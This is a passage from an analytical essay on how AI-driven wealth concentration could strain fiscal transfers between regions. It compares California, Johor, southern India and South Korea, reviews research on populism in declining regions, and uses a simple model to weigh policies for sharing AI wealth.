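The federal deficit explains part of the difference. Holland and Schumacher include spending that the government pays for by borrowing, so the average state got back more than it paid in during 2023. USAFacts leaves out spending with no clear location, such as interest on the national debt (*Ask an Analyst*, 2026). By that method, the average state paid in $635 more per resident than it got back in 2024, although the government borrowed heavily that year. Measured against the average state, California's net contribution was about $147 billion in 2023 and $250 billion in 2024.

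Delayed tax payments probably explain some of the remaining gap. After storms in early 2023, the IRS, the federal tax agency, let most Californians delay their spring payments until the autumn. The fiscal year ends on 30 September, so the delay moved revenue from fiscal year 2023 into fiscal year 2024. Residents of Los Angeles County got a similar extension after the fires of January 2025.

USAFacts also relies on IRS records of where the agency collects taxes. A company with staff in many states usually files from one address, so some of the tax on employees elsewhere is counted as California's. The same effect makes Nebraska the largest net contributor per resident in 2024. Its business taxes per resident were about six times the national average, and Berkshire Hathaway is based in Omaha. Texas paid in $68.1 billion in 2024 by USAFacts' figures but received $80 billion in 2023 by Holland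 and Schumacher's.

A reasonable estimate of the underlying transfer is therefore $150 billion to $200 billion a year, or 3.5% to 4.7% of California's $4.25 trillion economy. That share is within the range of the official estimates for Catalonia. Federal tax on stock pay at large technology companies may account for about a fifth of the transfer.

California's net contribution is still well below the smallest estimated loss from independence in Europe, 8.5% of GDP for Scotland. If the federal government taxed all income at a flat 17%, California's contribution would reach 8.5% of its economy only when its income per head was twice the national average, compared with about 1.2 times now. Progressive tax rates would lower that threshold somewhat. The Bay Area already produces roughly twice the national average per head, but it has no government of its own that could demand autonomy.

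### The threat to withhold federal taxes

In June 2025, while the Trump administration was considering cuts in federal funds to California, Governor Gavin Newsom suggested that the state might withhold the taxes it pays to Washington. Tax experts told CalMatters that they did not see what the state could withhold, because residents and businesses pay the federal government directly. Newsom's spokesperson said he was not asking people to stop paying. The state was looking for ways to keep some of the money that the state government itself sends to Washington.

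California does send Washington some money, because it deducts federal taxes from its workers' pay. If it had 500,000 employees earning $90,000 on average, and a fifth of their pay went in federal tax, it could keep back $9 billion a year from Washington. Federal law treats deducted tax as money held in trust, and the officials responsible can be personally liable for it. Washington could also retaliate, since California relies on $100.9 billion of federal money for medical programmes alone.

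Gale and West call withholding federal taxes "soft secession", a term some state leaders have used. They think the budget gap could give the paying states leverage over federal policy, but this leverage appears small based on the arithmetic. Other people use the phrase more loosely, for states that refuse to cooperate with federal agencies or build their own substitutes. One example is the health alliance that California, Washington and Oregon formed to issue their own vaccine guidance. This kind of resistance is much easier for a state because it doesn't depend on tax money that the federal government collects.

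Jared Walczak of the Tax Foundation, a right-leaning think tank, told CalMatters that complaints about being a "donor state" are disingenuous unless California's politicians also object to Medicare, Medicaid and Social Security. He has a point, since these programmes and progressive taxes produce much of the gap between what California pays in federal taxes and what it gets back, and California's Democrats support both. But politicians can accept the programmes and still object when a president threatens to cut off their state's share.

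This also distinguishes Newsom's complaint from the nationalism of the rich. In his tax-day statement of April 2026, he blamed President Trump, not the states that receive money. In *Is California a Donor State?*, the California Budget Center criticises the 2025 federal budget law for cutting health care and food assistance, which it expects to widen the gap between what California pays and what it receives. The centre wants Washington to spend more on these services, whereas Flemish separatists wanted to stop paying for such programmes in Wallonia.

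### Can party identity replace language?

Support for secession in the United States depends heavily on who is president. In 2024, under Joe Biden, about one in four Americans told YouGov they would support their state seceding, and Republicans were more likely to do so than Democrats. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, Democrats were the more likely supporters, according to YouGov's *How many Americans want their state to secede*. Support had fallen by 15 points among Republicans and 5 points overall. Democrats in states that voted for Kamala Harris were especially likely to support secession.

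Almost half of secession supporters had no plan for what their state should do afterwards, according to Puerto Rico Report's *Do States Still Support Independence More Than Puerto Rico?*. Those with a plan were split about evenly between joining other states in a new country and having their state stand alone. In Catalonia, support for independence stayed high under both conservative and Socialist prime ministers, so it was more than a protest against one leader.

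A Californian Democrat who dislikes federal policy can wait for the next election, because Democrats live in every state and can win the presidency and Congress. Catalan speakers, by contrast, will always be a minority in Spain. Party loyalty can still be strong. In Pell Center's *Nationwide Survey* (2026), 48% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans said that being a Democrat or a Republican was extremely or very important to their identity.

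Desmet and colleagues' formula gives a rough measure of the difference. If California left and kept its tax rates, its government would have about 14% as much to spend on public goods as the whole country did. With the researchers' values, public goods would be worth 30% less to each Californian, because fewer people would share their cost. If a region's language group went from a tenth of the old country to all of the new one, its people would value the same public goods 58% more, enough to make up for a 30% loss.

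Harris won about 48% of the national vote in 2024 and 58% of California's, so independence would increase the share of people in a Californian Democrat's political group by only about a fifth. That would make public goods worth about 4% more to them. Even at the highest weight on group size that the formula allows, the gain would be about 22%, and leaving would still make public goods worth less overall. The researchers fitted the formula to language, and people may object more to the other party's policies than to a different language. But more than a third of California's voters chose Trump, so independence would not give the state a shared political identity.

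People who work in AI hubs may also feel more connected to the country than most Americans. In UMass's *Views on the Nation and What Makes Us American* (2026), 82% of respondents with postgraduate degrees thought Americans had more in common than not, compared with 66% of those with a high school education or less.

Campaigners for Californian independence, or "Calexit", say a recent poll found record support, up from 16% in 2018. Their director said that passing a ballot measure would be a "steep uphill climb", particularly if it did not offer special autonomous status as an option, according to SAN's *‘Calexit’?*. A vote in California would not be enough to leave, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1869 that a state can do so only through revolution or with the consent of the other states.

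### Quarrels over AI regulation

Washington and California have also fought over who should regulate AI. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband grants from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome.

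The dispute adds to the state government's grievances, but it divides the hub. Much of the AI industry has lobbied for a single federal law that would override state ones, so many companies and investors have sided with the federal government against the state on this issue. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, was an exception. In Catalonia, by contrast, the regional government and a large part of the middle class both opposed the central government in Madrid.

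Company owners and their state government would have more interests in common if the federal government tried to take control of AI companies or block their products. The state could then present autonomy as a way to protect the industry. But a company that depends on federal contracts, research visas and permission to export would risk a lot by backing a state against the federal government.

### Owners and companies that leave on their own

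A founder who dislikes California's taxes can move to Texas or Florida in a few months, without the region having to hold a referendum or secede. People who move to Puerto Rico, a US territory, can also avoid federal tax on gains that accrue after the move, if they meet certain conditions.

Leaving the country costs more than moving to another state. When rich Americans give up their citizenship, the government taxes the gains on their assets as if they had sold everything the day before. A founder with $10 billion of shares that originally cost almost nothing would owe at least $2 billion at once. Founders who stay can put off the tax by not selling, so they have stronger reasons to move between states than to leave the United States.

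Some technology investors want to create new jurisdictions instead. Balaji Srinivasan argued in *The Network State* (2022) that people with shared values should organize online, buy land together in several places and eventually seek diplomatic recognition. But existing projects depend on host governments. Silicon Valley investors backed Próspera, a zone on the Honduran island of Roatán with its own low taxes and business rules, but in 2024 Honduras's supreme court declared the law behind such zones unconstitutional. Srinivasan opened his Network School in a special zone in Johor, where the Malaysian government decides which privileges residents get.

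An AI company would struggle to do its main work in such a place. That work needs large amounts of electricity and many skilled staff, and a zone abroad would also need advanced chips, whose export the US government controls. A holding company or a founder's legal residence can move there much more easily than a research laboratory.

Other investors have tried to change borders inside the country. Tim Draper, a venture capitalist, proposed dividing California into six states, one of them called Silicon Valley. California's Legislative Analyst's Office estimated in 2014 that Silicon Valley would be among the richest states in the country per head, while the new state of Central California would be among the poorest. The measure did not get enough valid signatures. A later version with three states qualified for the 2018 ballot, but the California Supreme Court removed it.

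Draper's plan would have ended transfers from the Bay Area to the rest of California, but a Silicon Valley state would still have been a large net contributor to the federal budget. Founders who move to another state take with them some of the money and influence that a campaign for autonomy would need. Those who stay can campaign within the state, as billionaires did against Proposition 40.

### Johor's demand for a quarter of its taxes

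Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, has one of Southeast Asia's largest clusters of data centres. Malaysia's statistics department called them the main driver of the state's economic growth in 2025. Johor's ruling family had complained about the federal government long before the data centres arrived. Tunku Ismail, who is regent while his father serves as Malaysia's king, said in 2024 that "Johor does not belong to Malaysia" and wanted the federal government to treat the state as a partner, according to The Star's *Johor should be treated as a federal partner, says TMJ* (2024).

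He now wants at least 25% of the federal tax collected in Johor returned to the state, so that it can "stand more independently", as The Star's *Johor Regent repeats call for 25% tax revenue return* (2026) reported. His figures appear in Nor Azura Md Amin (2026), in *Regent rejects 'leakage' claim, says Johor is being drained by Putrajaya*, referring to Malaysia's administrative capital. A state assemblyman, Pandak Ahmad, gave others when he asked for 40% in The Star's *Rep* (2025). In The Star's *State polls* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim replied that Johor gets back more than it pays:

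| Billions of ringgit a year | Paid by Johor | Received by Johor |
|---|---|---|
| Regent | Over 40 | 2 to 3 |
| Pandak Ahmad | 48 | 1.4 |
| Anwar, average for 2023–2025 | 14 | 16 |

A dollar is worth about four ringgit. In counting what Johor receives, Anwar includes all federal spending there, including spending on services, while the Johor politicians appear to count mainly the money that goes to the state government. The difference in revenue is harder to explain. The larger totals may include taxes collected in Johor but ultimately paid by people elsewhere, such as duties on goods that pass through its ports.

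Johor's own revenue was RM2.68 billion in 2025. A quarter of Anwar's figure would add RM3.5 billion, and a quarter of the regent's would add at least RM10 billion. Either would more than double the state's revenue, which helps explain why the state government keeps asking even though Anwar says the question "does not arise".

Malaysian states have very little tax of their own. In 2022 they received RM926 per resident, mostly from land, which was about a tenth of what the federal government received, according to ISEAS (2023), a research institute in Singapore. A data centre therefore pays the state mainly when it acquires or converts land, while the federal government taxes its profits every year. For some AI investments in a special zone that Johor shares with Singapore, the federal government has cut company tax from 24% to 5%. This would reduce the quarter share of the tax that Johor demands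 from 6% of profits to 1.25%.

Residents also worry about water. Johor has approved 21 million litres a day for 19 data centres, which had asked for 73 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026). That is about 1% of the state's treated water, and the state government denies that data centres caused its reservoirs to fall. Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, complains more about paying for federal duties. In Free Malaysia Today's *Johor mahu 25% hasil cukai dikembalikan Putrajaya* (2026), he listed police housing repairs, school improvements and support for clinics among them.

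Johor is demanding autonomy within Malaysia. The country's two Borneo states, Sabah and Sarawak, provide a model because they have powers that other states lack, including the right to collect sales tax. Penang, another industrial state, wants 20% of its taxes back, according to Aliran's *Federalism*. If Johor got its share of taxes, other states would probably ask for the same, much as Spanish regions copied Catalonia.

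The dispute has stayed within normal politics. Onn Hafiz's coalition, Barisan Nasional, grew stronger in the Johor election of 11 July 2026, while Anwar's coalition lost support, according to RSIS (2026). Both coalitions belong to the federal government, so each has a reason to bargain. Anwar has told Johor to negotiate and says it does not matter which government spends the money. But the regent wants Johor to decide, which Anwar's answer does not address.

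### India's southern states

India's five southern states, Karnataka, Tamil Nadu, Kerala, Andhra Pradesh and Telangana, have about a fifth of the country's people and about 30% of its output. Bengaluru, in Karnataka, is the centre of India's technology industry. Andhra Pradesh is becoming a compute hub, and Google announced a $15 billion AI data centre project there in October 2025. The south's main languages belong to a different family from Hindi, so judging by evidence from other countries, separatism should be likely there.

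Every five years a Finance Commission recommends how to share central taxes with the states. The Sixteenth Commission, whose recommendations apply from April 2026 to March 2031, kept the states' total at 41% of the shareable taxes but changed the weights that divide it:

| Criterion | Fifteenth Commission | Sixteenth Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Low income per head | 45% | 42.5% |
| Population | 15% | 17.5% |
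| Area | 15% | 10% |
| Forest | 10% | 10% |
| Slower population growth | 12.5% | 10% |
| Tax effort | 2.5% | 0% |
| Contribution to GDP | 0% | 10% |

The five southern states' share rose from 15.8% to 17.0%. Karnataka's rose most, from 3.65% to 4.13%, a gain of about ₹74 billion (roughly $0.8 billion) in the first year. That is still less than the 4.71% it had under the Fourteenth Commission. Because GDP now carries weight, an AI boom in Bengaluru would push Karnataka's share up as well as down.

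India's southern leaders resent paying into the national tax pool much more than they resent hosting technology companies. In February 2024 Karnataka's government took its protest to Delhi. A week earlier D. K. Suresh, one of the state's members of parliament, said that the south might be forced to demand a separate country. Leaders of his party disowned the remark, and he lost his seat that June.

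Tamil Nadu once had a serious movement for a separate southern country. The party behind it, the DMK, dropped the demand in the early 1960s, when parliament amended the constitution to require candidates to swear to uphold India's integrity. The government had also drawn state borders along language lines in 1956, so Tamil speakers already had a state of their own. Southern parties have since had influence in Delhi. After the 2024 election, Prime Minister Narendra Modi needed the votes of Andhra Pradesh's governing party to keep his majority.

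That influence could weaken if parliament redistributes its seats. Each state's share of seats in the lower house has long been based on the 1971 census, and the south's population has since grown more slowly than the north's. The south would then pay in with less say over how the country spends the money, which is more dangerous than the payment alone. In 2025 Tamil Nadu's government, again led by the DMK, set up a committee on how to restore powers that the government thinks the centre has taken from the states.

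### South Korea's chip cities

The chip cities of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, have already resisted sharing their taxes. In 2016 the national government planned to change the rules for the province's grants to its municipalities and to pool half of their local company tax. Six richer cities stood to lose, including Suwon, Hwaseong and Yongin, where Samsung has its headquarters and several plants. Lee Jae-myung, then mayor of nearby Seongnam, went on hunger strike for eleven days. The government changed the grant rules anyway.

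The protest never became a demand for regional autonomy. The cities have no separate language or history, and they depend on the national government for power lines, water and industrial land. Lee became president of South Korea in 2025, which shows that ambitious politicians from Gyeonggi can win national office and have little reason to seek independence.

Regions without chip plants bear much of the burden of powering them. The new chip complexes in Yongin will need about 15 gigawatts of electricity, roughly a sixth of South Korea's peak demand. Much of that power would have to come over new lines from the south-west and from Chungcheong, south of Seoul, where many residents oppose them. Thermal power stations pay a local tax of 0.6 won per kilowatt-hour. Even if they supplied all 15 gigawatts around the clock, the tax would raise only about 79 billion won ($55 million) a year for all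 the places that host them. Politicians in the south-west have asked the government to move part of the Yongin development to their region.

### When a hub would ask for more

California is unlikely to seek independence while its contribution is about 4% of its economy and its Democrats can still win national elections. Autonomy would become more attractive if AI raised the state's income per head towards twice the national average and most people expected it to stay there. The owners of AI companies would also have to decide that the state government protected them better than the federal government did. At present they fund campaigns against state taxes and lobby the federal government to override state laws.

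An early sign of a push for autonomy would be a change in what California demands. Newsom has complained that Washington spends too little in the state. A request from a governor to collect federal taxes and pay Washington an agreed sum, as the Basque government does, would be much more serious. Another warning would be support for secession staying high among Californian Democrats after their party had won back the presidency, because it would show that people were no longer just objecting to Trump. Founders moving to Florida are a sign against a push for autonomy, since they can leave without the region's help.

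A compute hub has a stronger case for autonomy when the national government taxes the profits and the hub pays for the roads, water and power. Loudoun County has little to complain about, because its property tax on data centres pays for schools. Virginia received about $110 billion more from Washington in 2025 than it paid, according to Marsden, mainly because of military bases and federal contracts. Johor can complain that Malaysia's federal government taxes the profits while the state pays for the infrastructure, and its ruling family has its own claim to people's loyalty.

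Johor's government also approves the land and water that AI companies need. So far it has limited water on technical grounds, but it could use data centres to bargain for autonomy by refusing permits until the federal government returned more tax. An Indian state could do the same with land, but companies could build their next data centre in a neighbouring state. The threat would therefore work best in a place with something rare, such as Johor's position next to Singapore.

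## What does concentration do to the other regions?

A region without AI companies can lose from the boom in two ways. Its firms may replace local workers with software from elsewhere, and its government may come to rely on taxes that people in the hubs pay. Such a region rarely wants to leave its country, because it would lose that tax money. Its voters are more likely to turn against the national governing parties.

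### Where AI raises output and where it displaces work

So far AI development has gathered in a few places, while everyday use has spread more widely. Thirty metropolitan areas have two thirds of American AI job postings, according to Brookings' *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven*. Use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude ranged from 3.82 times what population would predict in Washington, D.C., to 0.21 times in Mississippi. Buarque, Casas and colleagues found a similar split in the EU. Most AI patents came from a small group of regions in Germany, France, Sweden, the Netherlands and northern Italy. Workers in many other regions also used AI, often before their employers had any plan for it, but few firms there had formally adopted it.

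Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, found that each doubling of a region's AI patenting lowered workers' share of income by 0.5% to 1.6%. An earlier version, *Unslicing the pie* (2024), gave 0.7% to 1.6%. Labour's average share was 52%, so one doubling would reduce it to between 51.2% and 51.7%. These measurements cover the regions that file the patents, so they show income moving from workers to owners where AI is produced, but not what happens in regions that only buy it.

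Evidence on job losses is mixed. Minniti and colleagues cite research by Bonfiglioli and others on American local labour markets from 2000 to 2020, which found that AI generally reduced employment and widened the gaps between areas. *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?* (2026) cites a similar result, with employment falling most in middle-skill and non-technical jobs. Yet national studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Both findings can be right if jobs lost in one area reappear in another.

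Oxford Economics' *AI will deepen regional inequality* (2026) forecasts that large cities with many professional firms will gain the most and that industrial and rural areas will fall behind. Caixin Global (2026) lists New York, San Francisco, London and Beijing among the expected winners. The forecast depends on AI making lawyers and consultants more productive. If AI replaced them instead, the same cities could lose the most work.

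### Could other regions catch up?

A region can use AI without having developed it. A rural clinic can rent the same model as a bank in New York, and competition between AI companies lowers the price for both. The OECD finds that generative AI has made adoption easier, because firms can use models others have trained. However, it also finds that the leading regions have recently pulled further ahead.

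AI may also narrow the gap between graduates and other workers. Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) estimated that AI cut the wage costs of high-skilled workers relative to low-skilled ones by nearly 7% in European regions. High-skilled workers cluster in rich cities, so gaps between regions could shrink too. But most of the effect came from countries that specialize in AI, and lower pay for graduates elsewhere does not make a poor region richer.

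Brookings cites research by the economist Aakash Kalyani and others, who estimate that the jobs a new technology creates take about 50 years to disperse fully. AI services reach every region with an internet connection at once, so their use could spread much faster than the well-paid work of building them.

People can also move to the hubs, if they can afford to live there. Suppose a nurse earning $60,000 could earn $90,000 in a hub and would pay 30% of the raise in tax, leaving $21,000. If the nurse's rent rose from $12,000 to $36,000 a year, the nurse would lose $3,000 by moving, and the hub's landlords would collect more than the after-tax raise. If the hub built enough housing to keep the rent at $24,000, the nurse would gain $9,000.

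Income gaps between American states narrowed steadily from 1940 to about 1980. Migration between regions has since fallen to about half its earlier average, and whether people move now depends more on their skills. When most of those leaving are young graduates, the graduates benefit, but their home region has fewer taxpayers to support its schools and pensioners.

### Losing the tax base

When a company replaces local staff with AI, the region loses the tax on their wages and gains little in return. Suppose a company replaces 100 clerks earning $50,000 each with an AI service that costs $1 million a year. With a 5% income tax, the state loses $250,000 a year until the clerks find other work. The company's profit rises by $4 million. If the state taxes profits according to sales, as California does, and the company makes 5% of its sales in the state, only $200,000 of the increase is taxable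 there. At a 5% rate, the state collects $10,000.

In the three-region example, suppose the boom raises the richest region's income to 300 but AI displaces work in the middle region, where income falls from 100 to 80. The middle region now pays 24 per head in national tax and receives 43. Before the boom it received as much as it paid, but now it gains 19 per head, or 24% of its income. Its own 10% tax also raises 8 per head instead of 10, so it would need a rate of 12.5% to pay for the same schools, and a higher rate could drive more people away.

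### Depending on one region's fortunes

The hub in this example supplies 70% of national tax revenue, up from half before the boom. If the hub's income then fell back to 150, national spending per head would drop from 43 to 28 in every region. The poorest region, where incomes had not changed, would lose 15 per head, equal to 30% of its income.

The United States is far from this point, since California produces only about 14% of national output. South Korea is closer to it. By law, its national government passes about 19% of most national taxes to local governments. In 2023 tax revenue fell far short of the forecast, partly because chip companies' profits had collapsed, so grants shrank even for places that had never had a chip plant.

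### Competing with tax breaks

A region with few AI companies can still try to attract a data centre. Suppose a company will build in one of two similar states and would owe $60 million in sales tax in either. If one state offers $10 million off, it collects $50 million for certain, which is better than an even chance of $60 million. The other state is then better off offering $20 million off than losing the project. The bidding can continue until the winning state collects none of the $60 million, even though the company would have built in one of the two states anyway.

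The breaks have cost far more than states expected, according to figures from Bloomberg Government and, for Georgia, from the advocacy group Good Jobs First, whose report AutoInformed summarized:

| State | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | $130 million | Over $1 billion |
| Illinois | $10 million | $370 million |
| Georgia | About $330 million | $2.5 billion |

The state awards Georgia's exemption, but it is also projected to cost local governments $1.1 billion in 2026. Good Jobs First opposes these tax breaks, but states' own estimates show the rise in cost. There is no reliable national total because at least 14 states do not disclose their losses, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the group's work.

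Washington State shows how a poorer area can lose its tax advantage. In 2010 legislators exempted data centres in rural counties from sales tax to encourage growth there. Twelve years later they extended the exemption to three counties in and around Seattle (Robinson, 2026, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*). Rural counties then had to compete on equal tax terms with one of the richest areas in the country. Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to end the last exemption for new data centres.

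Because data centres employ so few people, a region that gives up the tax gets little else in return. According to Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026), more than a dozen states were curtailing or rewriting their exemptions by March 2026, partly because of signs that companies would build many data centres without them. Ohio's exemptions cost the state $1.5 billion in 2025, and a bill there would stop new ones, but Focal News' *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax Break* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass.

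### Why declining places vote against the system

In *The Rise of Populism and the Revenge of the Places That Don't Matter* (2020), the economic geographer Andrés Rodríguez-Pose argues that long economic decline turns residents against established parties and institutions, and that decline matters more than inequality between individuals. In his account, people who remember a prosperous past and see other regions doing better conclude that the political system has abandoned them. People in a region that was always poor may be less angry than people in a richer one that has stagnated.

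Rodríguez-Pose and other researchers score a region's decline from zero to nine. They add a point each time its output per head, productivity or employment grew more slowly than in the EU, in its own country or in its own past. Across up to 1,166 small EU regions, strongly Eurosceptic parties won more votes in the 2018–2022 national elections where this score was higher, after the researchers allowed for income, age, education, migration and other differences. The link was more than eight times as strong for a region's average score since 2001 as for its 2018 score alone. Some of that difference may be statistical, because a long average is a less noisy measure of decline.

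The simple correlation between regional decline and Eurosceptic voting, before controlling for other differences, was not statistically significant. Eurosceptic parties did well in Milan and Dresden, although neither city scored badly on decline. With other factors held equal, wealthier regions also gave these parties more votes. Decline is therefore one of several causes.

American elections show a similar pattern. In 2024 Kamala Harris won 376 counties that produced 60% of national output, and Donald Trump won 2,523 that produced the other 40%, according to Brookings (2024). EIG, a think tank that studies struggling areas, found in *Left-behind counties have left behind Democrats* (2024) that Trump won 86% of the 907 left-behind counties with official results. He won 91% of the rural ones, but Harris won 91% of the large urban ones. Knowing that an area is declining therefore does not predict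 its vote well without also knowing whether it is rural or urban.

None of this evidence concerns AI, which is too recent to have caused decades of decline. If Rodríguez-Pose is right, the places to watch are those with something to lose, such as a middle-income city that depends on office work AI can do, rather than the poorest places. Any political effect would probably build slowly.

Discontent in left-behind regions can also push other regions towards secession. In 2016 majorities in England and Wales voted to take the United Kingdom out of the EU, while most Scottish voters wanted to stay, and the Scottish government then demanded a second independence referendum. American Democrats are also more likely to support secession when Trump is president, and his strongest areas include most left-behind counties.

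### Do people want transfers or local work?

Most of the evidence comes from EU funds for poorer regions. A region qualifies for much more money if its output per head is at most 75% of the EU average, so researchers can compare regions just below the line with very similar ones just above it. Using this comparison and two other methods, Gold and Lehr (2025), in *Paying Off Populism*, found that the money cut the far-right vote in European elections by about 2.5 percentage points but did not reduce the far-left vote. The science news service idw puts the cost at €100 per resident for each half-point cut in the far-right vote. *Does cohesion policy reduce EU discontent and Euroscepticism?*, which covers more than 63,000 electoral districts, also links the funds to a lower anti-EU vote.

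Other researchers found that spending alone does little to raise support for the EU. Ward, Tilley and Hobolt, in *Why regional spending does not affect support for the European Union*, matched very local EU spending in Wales to surveys taken at the Brexit referendum and in later years, and found no link between the two. Riccardo Crescenzi and colleagues compared neighbouring parts of Wales and south-west England and also found that EU funds had no average effect on the referendum vote. But Euroscepticism was lower where the funds came with falling unemployment, according to an LSE blog post (2019). This suggests that people respond more to local jobs than to spending.

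American experience after the pandemic fits this pattern less well. The most distressed counties gained jobs faster, yet Democrats, who held the presidency, made no gains outside the big cities in 2024, according to the think tank Equitable Growth. But prices had also risen sharply, and three or four years of hiring may not undo decades of decline.

In *A False Promise for the Left Behind*, Lang and Lattmann (2026) combined EU surveys of 1.4 million people from 1990 to 2024 and found that the funds reduced discontent only among people with senior jobs, high incomes or more education. A survey experiment with about 2,000 Germans gave the same result. This is probably because firms, not residents, apply for the money, and managers see the benefit most directly.

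This is hard to reconcile with a 2.5-point fall in the far-right vote. If the better-off groups were a third of voters and nobody else changed their vote, the far right would have to lose 7.5 points among them to produce that fall. Far-right parties averaged only 10% to 21% of the vote in the elections that Gold and Lehr studied, and probably less among graduates. Lang and Lattmann measured attitudes towards the EU rather than votes, which may explain part of the difference.

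Neither study tests pensions and health care, the transfers that matter most within a country, because these go directly to people. Gold and Lehr cite research by Thiemo Fetzer, who found that British cuts to public spending after 2010 increased the vote to leave the EU. People may therefore punish a government for taking transfers away even if they give it little credit for providing them.

National transfers probably prevent some discontent, and local jobs probably prevent more where they last. But each remedy can provoke a backlash at first. Simulations of radical voting suggest that easier migration can increase the radical vote in the regions people leave, while more redistribution can increase it in the rich regions that pay.

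## How could a country share AI wealth between its regions?

When AI makes one region much richer, a national government has more money to share, but sharing it may give the hub a reason to leave. This section compares four ways of handling this, using the three-region example with the same assumptions as before. After the boom, incomes are 300, 100 and 50 per head, and leaving would cost the hub 12% of its income, or 36 per head. In a crash, the hub's income falls to 60 and the other two regions' incomes don't change.

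1. Present rules: the government levies a 30% tax and spends the same per head everywhere.
2. Cap: the rules stay the same, but no region's net contribution may exceed 10% of its income.
3. Equal payment: the rules stay the same, and the government adds a 20% tax on AI profits and capital gains, which it pays out to every resident in equal sums.
4. Fund: the government holds spending at the old 30 per head and saves the extra revenue.

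| Per head | Hub's net contribution, boom | Hub's gain from leaving | Public spending in poorest region, boom | Public spending in poorest region, crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 45 | 9 | 45 | 21 |
| Cap | 30 | −6 | 37.5 | 21 |
| Equal payment | 65 | 29 | 45, plus 10 in cash | 21 |
| Fund | 45 to 60 | 9 to 24 | 30 | 30 |

### Keeping the present rules

Under these rules, 20% of the hub's extra income goes outside the region, and the hub would gain 9 per head by leaving. The poorer regions do well while the boom lasts.

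The crash does the most damage here. Spending drops from 45 to 21 per head, well below its level before the boom. If the poorest region had hired teachers with the new money, it would have to lay off those teachers and some of its existing staff.

### Capping what the hub pays

A cap of 10% reduces the hub's payment from 45 to 30, so the other regions lose 15 between them. If they split the loss equally, each has 37.5 per head to spend, which is still more than before the boom. The hub has 60 per head and is now 6 per head better off staying than leaving.

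A cap just under 12% would also have kept the hub from leaving, and the other regions would have lost about 9 instead of 15. But nobody knows how much a hub would lose by leaving. If the loss were a fixed 18 per head, the hub would gain 12 by leaving even with the 10% cap.

Once the hub reaches the cap, the other regions also receive only 10 of every extra 100 it earns, compared with 20 under the present rules. In a crash the cap has no effect, because the hub no longer makes a net contribution. Spending falls to 21 in every region, and it falls most in the hub, which had been spending 60.

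A government could reach the same figure for the hub by cutting the national tax rate to 20%. The poorest region would then receive a net 20 instead of 22.5. But the government would avoid making a special rule for one region, which other regions might resent or demand for themselves.

A legal cap also needs an official figure for net contributions, and the method of calculating it can determine whether a region is over the limit. In the earlier example of a national deficit, the richest region contributed either 15 or 22.5 out of an income of 150, depending on the method. That is 10% or 15% of its income, so only the second figure would exceed a 10% cap. Such a cap would not yet affect California, because even the highest recent estimate of the state's contribution, $275.6 billion, is about 6.5% of its economy. Australia's floor for Western Australia, which cost over four times as much as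 forecast, shows the risk of promising a limit before anyone knows how long a boom will last.

### An equal payment to every resident

Suppose 150 of the hub's 300 per head is AI profits and capital gains. A 20% tax on that 150 raises 30 per hub resident, enough to pay 10 to everyone in the country. A nurse who owns no AI shares gets 10 whether she lives in the hub or in the poorest region, while a founder with 1,000 of AI income pays 200 and gets 10 back.

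Individuals pay and receive the money, but it still crosses regional borders because most of those who pay live in one place. The hub's net contribution rises to 65. The cheque mainly changes which hub residents have reason to object. Most come out ahead, so a campaign against the tax would have to persuade them to give up a cheque. But an independent hub could levy the same tax and pay each resident about 26. The cheque would give residents a reason to stay in the country only if they doubted that an independent hub would do this, or expected the founders to move away.

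For a resident of the poorest region, a payment of 10 is a fifth of average income, but it does little for services. If the region taxed the payments at its usual 10%, it would raise only 1 per head for schools. The payment would also disappear in a crash, when public spending would be falling too.

In the United States, a tax raising $100 billion a year would fund a payment of about $290 to each resident. If Californians paid half of the tax, the state's net contribution would rise by about $38 billion, or 0.9% of its economy.

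A government could share ownership instead, an idea known as universal basic capital. If every resident in the example held an equal stake in the AI companies, incomes would be 200, 150 and 100. The hub's net contribution would be only 15, because less income would need to move through the budget. But the hub's current owners would lose far more than under any of the taxes, so a government would more plausibly build up the stakes gradually. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again.

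### Which regions each tax reaches

Economists have recently compared many taxes on AI, but mostly in models with one government and no regions. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask how a government should raise money if machines do nearly all paid work and wages therefore yield little tax. They recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes while people still buy most of what the economy produces. If AI systems later absorb much of the output for their own purposes, they recommend taxing the systems' capital directly. Throughout, they favour taxing economic rent, such as monopoly profits or the value of land.

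Growiec and colleagues compare policies by how much they would reduce inequality. In their model, AI software eventually becomes abundant while the computers and robots it runs on stay scarce, so nearly all income goes to the owners of that hardware. Taxing capital and sharing out the proceeds therefore works well, as does universal basic capital. A tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, helps at first, but its effect fades as software's share of income shrinks.

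Korinek and Lockwood would mostly put off a tax on computing hardware because it discourages investment. Growiec and colleagues, by contrast, expect such a tax to reduce inequality even before machines can do all work, but they do not calculate how much investment would fall.

The choice matters to regions because each tax takes its money from different places:

| National tax | Where most of the money comes from |
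|---|---|
| Consumption | Wherever people spend |
| Tokens, charged to consumers | Wherever people use AI |
| Computing hardware | Owners and customers of data centres |
| Company profits | Wherever shareholders live |
| Land | Company hubs, where land is dearest |

A consumption tax, which is Korinek and Lockwood's main recommendation, would favour the hub because rich people save a larger share of their income. If hub residents saved a third of theirs and nobody else saved anything, the government would have to take about 39% of what people spend to raise as much as the 30% income tax. The hub's net contribution would drop from 45 to 32, which is low enough to keep it in the country. The middle region would receive 6 instead of 15, and the poorest 26 instead of 30. A consumption tax would therefore ease a hub's grievance at the expense of other regions unless the government also increased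 its payments to them.

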